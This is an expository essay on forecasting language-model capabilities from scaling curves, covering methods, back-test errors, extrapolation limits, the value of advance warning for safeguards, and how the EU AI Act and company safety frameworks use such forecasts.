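A flat average can also hide changes that signal a later rise. Wu and Lo found that scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions below the threshold, and they used this to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They ranked questions by how well the smaller models did on them and divided them into three groups. On the hard questions, scores fell with scale and then rose. On one such question, about which way heat doesn't flow, small models tended to prefer an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". On the easy questions, scores rose, fell and rose again.

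Wu and Lo fitted a degree-2 polynomial to the hard group and a degree-5 polynomial to the easy group, using only models below the threshold. They extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models. On MMLU, this method captured a rise that an ordinary sigmoid missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

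The forecast depends heavily on the choice of polynomial. A degree-2 curve that has begun to turn upwards must keep rising, and Wu and Lo chose the degrees after seeing the pattern. Polynomials of degree 4 and 6 for the hard group, and of degree 7 for the easy group, forecast poorly. Wu and Lo also picked the thresholds by eye, when they could already see the larger models' results. For MMLU, the threshold was about 3.2 × 10^22 operations. When they fitted only models below 2.0 × 10^22, the degree-5 version no longer captured the trend. The method is therefore better evidence that a rise can be visible in advance than that anyone can predict the scale at which it happens.

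A forecaster can also group questions by how their success rates change with compute, extrapolate only the groups that improve regularly, and convert the result into a score for the whole test. This avoids fitting one curve to questions that start improving at different scales. But the forecaster still can't extrapolate from a group with no successes. The small proxy model that Koh and colleagues used provides a signal on such questions, although they needed results from large models to interpret it.

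### Predictions from other benchmarks

The method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* relies on the tendency of benchmark scores to rise together. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute. The researchers then fitted a sigmoid to predict success on a new task from the three combinations.

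They fitted their curves to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the performance of 30 models trained with more. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, the errors were much smaller than those of forecasts from compute alone. For arithmetic, they had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter of its original value because too many models below the original cutoff already scored close to perfect.

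Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well but were somewhat off for GSM8K without written reasoning. In other tests, the method failed to predict the shape of the curve for phonetic transcription, possibly because none of the benchmarks measured the right ability. It predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models, but when the researchers held out a fifth of the models on one collection, it underestimated those models' scores.

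The published formulas imply that success at three-digit subtraction passes 50% at about 4 × 10^22 operations, measured as the compute of an equivalent Llama 2 model, and success at unscrambling words at about 1.1 × 10^24. Raising success from 10% to 90% takes about 6 times as much compute for subtraction and about 160 times as much for unscrambling. A forecaster who knew only the scale at which a capability first appears could therefore infer little about when a model will be reliable.

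However, the method requires the large model's scores on the other benchmarks, which a forecaster would also have to predict from compute before the model is trained. When Ruan and colleagues tried to forecast emergent tasks from compute within a single model family, they usually needed at least five models. Even then, for each of two families, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

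*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by estimating a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from a model's parameters and training tokens. Each model family has its own efficiency at turning these resources into skills, but all families share the same relationship between skills and benchmark scores. This lets a forecaster predict a larger model's performance without training several smaller models from the same family. The method was tested on 12 benchmarks, and the estimated skills were also used to predict performance on coding and emotional-intelligence tasks. Predictions could still be wrong for a task that depends on some other skill.

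### Back-tests from compute

In a back-test, a researcher forecasts the results of larger models from those of smaller ones, then compares the forecast with the larger models' actual results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 models of 11 designs. It used a scaling law to work out how much compute an efficiently trained model would need to match each model's loss, and fitted a sigmoid to the benchmark scores. When it extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the error on whole benchmarks averaged 6 percentage points. Over half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones, and steep rises were hard to predict from models that scored poorly.

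Epoch AI also projected that, if the trend continued, models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26. The second figure is about eight times the first, even though the forecast was for an average over many tasks.

An accurate forecast of an average can also depend on very few models. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes a forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The forecast was off by 0.05% in relative terms, but by 10.64% when one 1.4-billion-parameter model was left out of the fit. Forecasts for single tasks were much noisier, in line with the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* reports error margins of 5% and 10% for forecasts of models with 7 and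 13 billion parameters, made from models with up to 3 billion.

The threshold can also move after the forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the best scores that developers can expect from a given amount of compute after further training. These scores stayed stable over time for most tasks but kept rising for mathematical reasoning, where a threshold based on older models would therefore be too high for newer ones. Some abilities have no single threshold even within one training recipe, since Baherwani and colleagues found sizes at which some runs learned a task and others did not.

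### Why long tasks are the hardest to place

Small errors in a scaling curve grow over long tasks, and the invented model family from the product rule can show by how much. Its loss per token was (10^8/N)^0.3. For any exponent α, its 50% threshold for L tokens is

N50 = 10^8 × (L/0.69)^(1/α)

Suppose a forecaster measures the loss correctly at 10^8 parameters but estimates the exponent as 0.27 instead of 0.30.

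| Steps (tokens) | True threshold | Forecast threshold | Forecast ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 × 10^8 | 3.9 × 10^8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 9.9 × 10^15 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 15 |

If developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, the error in compute is the square of the error in parameter count, or about 7-fold for a ten-step task and 40-fold for a hundred-step task.

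An exponent error of this size is easy to make. A forecaster with two models, of 10^8 and 10^9 parameters, would estimate the exponent as 0.27 if they measured the larger model's loss as 0.54 instead of its true value, 0.50. Those losses correspond to getting a single token right 58% and 61% of the time, respectively.

An error in the estimated exponent affects the forecast more when the threshold is further from the measured model's size. If the estimate is 10% too low, the forecast is too high by a factor equal to the ninth root of the ratio between the threshold and that size. The threshold for a hundred steps is 16 million times the size of the measured model, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 6.3. That factor would fall to 3.8 if the forecast started from an accurate measurement at 10^10 parameters. A larger true exponent also reduces the error. If it were 0.9, roughly what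 GPT-3's addition scores implied, the threshold for a hundred steps would be only 250 times the size of the original measured model, and an estimate 10% too low would make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.8.

A small loss floor can cause a larger forecasting error than a wrong exponent. In the example, a floor of 0.005 per token raises the threshold for ten steps by only 28%, but raises the threshold for a hundred steps 71-fold. A forecaster could hardly detect such a floor in a model whose loss is 0.50.

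The forecaster also can't check the prediction by testing small models on the long task itself. At 10^9 parameters, the chance of getting a hundred tokens right is about 2 in 10^22, far too low to measure by repeated sampling. For long agent tasks, the forecaster has to account for recovery from mistakes and for failures that cluster. Time-horizon trends avoid some of these problems by extrapolating success on whole tasks, but they give a date instead of a scale.

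### How far a forecast should reach

Almost any smooth curve fits well over a short range, so researchers should extrapolate a formula well beyond its data before calling it a law. A reasonable standard is two orders of magnitude, meaning the forecast is for a model trained with at least 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Training that largest fitted model would cost a developer about 1% as much as training the target.

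The distance of an extrapolation has to be measured from the largest fitted model to the target model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), which adds prompt length to the formula, reports good results on held-out models that span three orders of magnitude of training compute. But even the largest of those models may not have used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest fitted model.

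The table compares the records of several methods on this measure. The figures for model ladders come from multiplying parameters by training tokens.

| Method | Target's compute ÷ largest fitted model's | Error | Success in the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 | Up to 0.1 in loss | At or near chance |
| PassUntil | About 2.5 | 0.05% to 19% of the score | Rare but measurable |
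| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average | Above chance |
| Sigmoid (Epoch AI) | 10 | 6 points on average | Some progress needed |
| Model ladders (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 80 and 190 | 0.3 to 11 points | Mostly above chance |
| OpenAI's coding forecast | At least 1,000 | Small, except on the easiest problems | At least one success per problem |
| Graded help (Van Adrichem and colleagues) | At least 1,000 | Within 3 points | Almost none without help |

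Model ladders nearly meet the standard for one target and exceed it for the other, though with large errors on some tests. OpenAI's forecast easily exceeds it, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall far short of its range. For tasks on which small models almost never succeed, only the graded-help method reaches two orders of magnitude.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports a much longer extrapolation that accurately predicts downstream performance at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. Its formula smoothly joins several power laws, so the curve can bend. For large-scale language tasks, its extrapolations by model size reach a little over one order of magnitude. The formula can describe a bend that has already begun, but a forecaster whose models all lie on the flat part of the curve has no data for estimating where the next bend will be.

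A distant forecast is also a weak test if the forecaster already knows the answer. In a back-test, a researcher can adjust the formula, the cutoff or the choice of tasks until the forecast works, even without meaning to. OpenAI avoided this by predicting in advance, as did Ruan and colleagues for the 20 newer models. Such choices can matter a lot. With Wu and Lo's method, a slightly earlier cutoff was enough to spoil one forecast.

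## What an advance forecast is worth to developers and regulators

A developer commits most of the cost of a training run before anybody can test the finished model, so a forecast of the model's abilities can affect whether the run goes ahead. It can also affect which safeguards the developer prepares, because filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model can take months to build. During the run, testers need to know when to start looking for a new ability. If that ability would make it easy to attack widely used software, the software's maintainers need enough warning to fix it.

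These decisions depend on time, but most of the methods above make forecasts in terms of compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the fine-tuning method would give about 6 to 13 months' notice, since it made predictions for models with 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute of those in the fit. Model ladders would give three to four years. At that growth rate, a fourfold error in the threshold compute would move the predicted date by a year.

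### When a forecast changes a decision

In an invented example, a developer's next model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. A safeguard costs $20 million and takes six months to build. If the model has the ability and no safeguard, it causes $500 million in damage. Without a forecast, always building the safeguard is cheaper, at $20 million compared with an average of $50 million for never building it. The table shows the average cost if the developer builds the safeguard only after a warning. In the last row, the safeguard is three months late and prevents half the damage.

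| Notice | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Average cost | Saving over always preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 0% | $2.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 6 months | 80% | 10% | $13.4 million | $6.6 million |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% | $23.0 million | None |
| 3 months | 80% | 10% | $33.4 million | None |

The developer should prepare whenever the chance of the ability is above 4%, which is the cost of the safeguard divided by the damage it prevents. With the forecast in the second row, the absence of a warning lowers the chance from 10% to 2.4%, so the developer can skip the safeguard. With the forecast in the third row, the absence of a warning lowers the chance only to 4.7%. The developer should then prepare with or without a warning, so the forecast is worth nothing even though it contains information.

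A forecast can be worth more when the safeguard is more expensive. If the safeguard costs $100 million, the cutoff rises to 20%, and a developer without a forecast would go without the safeguard, at an average cost of $50 million. The forecast in the second row would reduce that average to $27 million.

The cutoff also depends on who pays for the damage. If $400 million of it falls on other people, a developer who counts only its own losses will not build even the $20 million safeguard, although society would gain from it. A regulator may therefore want to act on a forecast that the developer has reason to ignore.

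### What the rules and company frameworks require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The rule gives regulators early notice because developers plan their compute in advance, but it does not require anyone to predict what the model will be able to do.

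The more direct forecasting duty is in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it define risk tiers based on what models can do and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The chapter does not prescribe a method or a standard of accuracy, so a company could satisfy it by extrapolating a trend over time, without any scaling curve for the tasks concerned.

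Company safety frameworks rely mostly on tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the twelve companies it covers define dangerous capability levels and compare them with model evaluation results.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closest to including a forecast. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To choose a threshold, the company must assume how much models can improve between assessments, and it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. In a 2025 version, Google DeepMind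 said it would, "where appropriate", assess the likelihood of exceptional capabilities before and during training. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones. Developers can test a finished model to find out whether it needs safeguards before release, but to find out in time whether it needs them during development, they need a forecast or tests during training. The draft framework (OpenAI,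 2023) named forecasting as one of its purposes.

OpenAI has since used both approaches. In December 2025 it was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. Planning this way amounts to always preparing, which makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from a surprise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, and published it the day after reaching it.

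Anthropic's original 2023 policy made lead time especially important. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It also planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, had grown fourfold. The fine-tuning method could predict across an increase of about the same size.

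Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and said one aim was greater transparency and accountability. The version in effect from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and risk reports with external review. Planning the safety work requires some forecast of what future models will be able to do, but a looser one than a prediction of when a model will cross a fixed threshold.

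### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later estimated how unexpected the model was by comparing its score on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks with the linear trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

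A forecaster who extended the trend would therefore have expected such a model in about November 2026. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and sets its alert threshold six months of normal progress below a critical level. If a jump of seven months came between tests, a model that just missed the alert at one test could be well past the critical level by the next. The company would need a margin of 13 months of normal progress to allow for that jump, and 19 months to allow for the top of Epoch AI's interval.

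The case also shows why testers should examine each part of a composite task separately. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation, but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. If a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of targets and can exploit 5% of those flaws, the product rule gives a 4% success rate for the whole attack. If the model can instead exploit 50% of the flaws it finds, the success rate rises to 40% without any improvement at finding them.

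The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so we can't tell from this result alone how sudden the change was.

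An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic released in April was much better. Anyone who had tested only the early checkpoint would have missed most of the jump.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi disputes that the model broke the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. In this view, the surprise was that developers could increase model size again. That would make forecasts by date less reliable, but not forecasts by compute, since a developer knows the size of its own planned training run. Outsiders usually don't know that size, which limits how well a regulator could have used the same method.

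### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tracks its models on an internal capability index. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company reported that the index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. It attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

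If extra compute explains Argon's score, a forecast that included the planned compute could have predicted it. To check this, Google DeepMind would have to use only earlier models to calculate the expected gain from the extra compute, then see whether Argon's score was still unusually high.

In November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if substantial help from AI has offset the growing difficulty of further progress, because the index could then still rise steadily. But a forecaster who extends the steady trend assumes that this balance will last.

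Release dates are also hard to predict because they depend on business decisions as well as capability, and a regulator who prepares for a date has to allow for both. In August 2026, FutureSearch (2026) forecast when Argon would become generally available. The release came on October 13, five months before the date by which FutureSearch had given it a 10% chance.

### From loss to research: the direct approach

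The most ambitious attempt to turn per-token loss into a forecast of what AI can do is the "direct approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at Epoch AI in 2023. It starts from the avoidable part of the loss, L − L0. If L0 is the true unpredictability of human text, this difference measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a model wrote a text and not a person. An ideal judge who reads n tokens of the model's writing gathers n(L − L0) nats of evidence. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

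n = ln 10/(L − L0)

tokens. As the loss falls, the model can write longer texts before the judge can tell. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that a model whose work stays indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a research paper could do the scientist's job. They treat the compute this would take as an upper bound, since AI might do the work without imitating people so closely.

Under the scaling law for ordinary text, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations has an avoidable loss of 0.138, so an ideal judge needs only about 17 tokens to tell its text from human text. For a paper of 5,000 tokens to pass as human, the avoidable loss would have to be 300 times smaller, and training would take about 10^38 operations. Human readers are much worse judges. If they need 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, training would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. If they need only 25 times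 as many, it would take about 50 times more operations than that. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much worse human readers are than an ideal judge, which is difficult to measure.

The loss floor, L0, is at least as serious a problem. For an ideal judge and a 5,000-token paper, the target avoidable loss is 0.0005, so an error of 0.001 in L0 is twice the quantity being predicted. The method also extends a power law far beyond any existing model.

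Another objection is that a model with a low average loss may still be unable to do research, since the step on which a proof depends may take up only a few tokens. A human reader might also accept a plausible paper whose experiments nobody had run. A model could then pass as a scientist without being able to do a scientist's work, and the estimate would no longer be an upper bound. On the other hand, reinforcement learning rewards results instead of imitation, so a model may become useful for research long before its writing could pass as human. The method can show how assumptions about loss affect a long-range forecast, but it is too uncertain to guide developers or regulators in preparing a particular safeguard.

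### Forecasts that use more than model size

A broader objection to scaling forecasts is that model size is no longer the main thing that changes. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools can all move a capability threshold without changing the number of parameters. *Composition-RL*, for example, reports gains from training on two-part problems.

This is a strong objection to any forecast based on parameters or pretraining compute alone, but researchers can also measure the other resources and include them in the formula. Van Adrichem and colleagues did something similar when they treated help as a second variable alongside compute. Success also rises regularly with the token budget on some agent benchmarks. A forecaster can estimate which combinations of training compute, reinforcement learning and inference compute would give 50% success, rather than a single threshold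 scale.

Each added variable requires more experiments and brings its own error. If three variables each add an independent uncertainty of a factor of three, the combined uncertainty is about a factor of seven. The variables' effects may also depend on each other, for example if longer reasoning helps only after reinforcement learning has trained the model to use it.

Current rules address a model's tools and computing resources mainly in testing. The *Safety and Security Chapter* calls for risk assessment to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Google DeepMind tries to use suitable tools and inference compute in its early warning tests. A forecast could state the same kinds of conditions, such as a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt and access to a web browser, so that testers could later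 check it fairly.

Developers can plan for the resources they control, but after release other people may build better tools or use far more tokens on each task. A forecast for one token budget does not cover a buyer who uses ten times as many. Regulators therefore need forecasts for several token budgets, and a new forecast when someone invents a tool that the original tests did not include.
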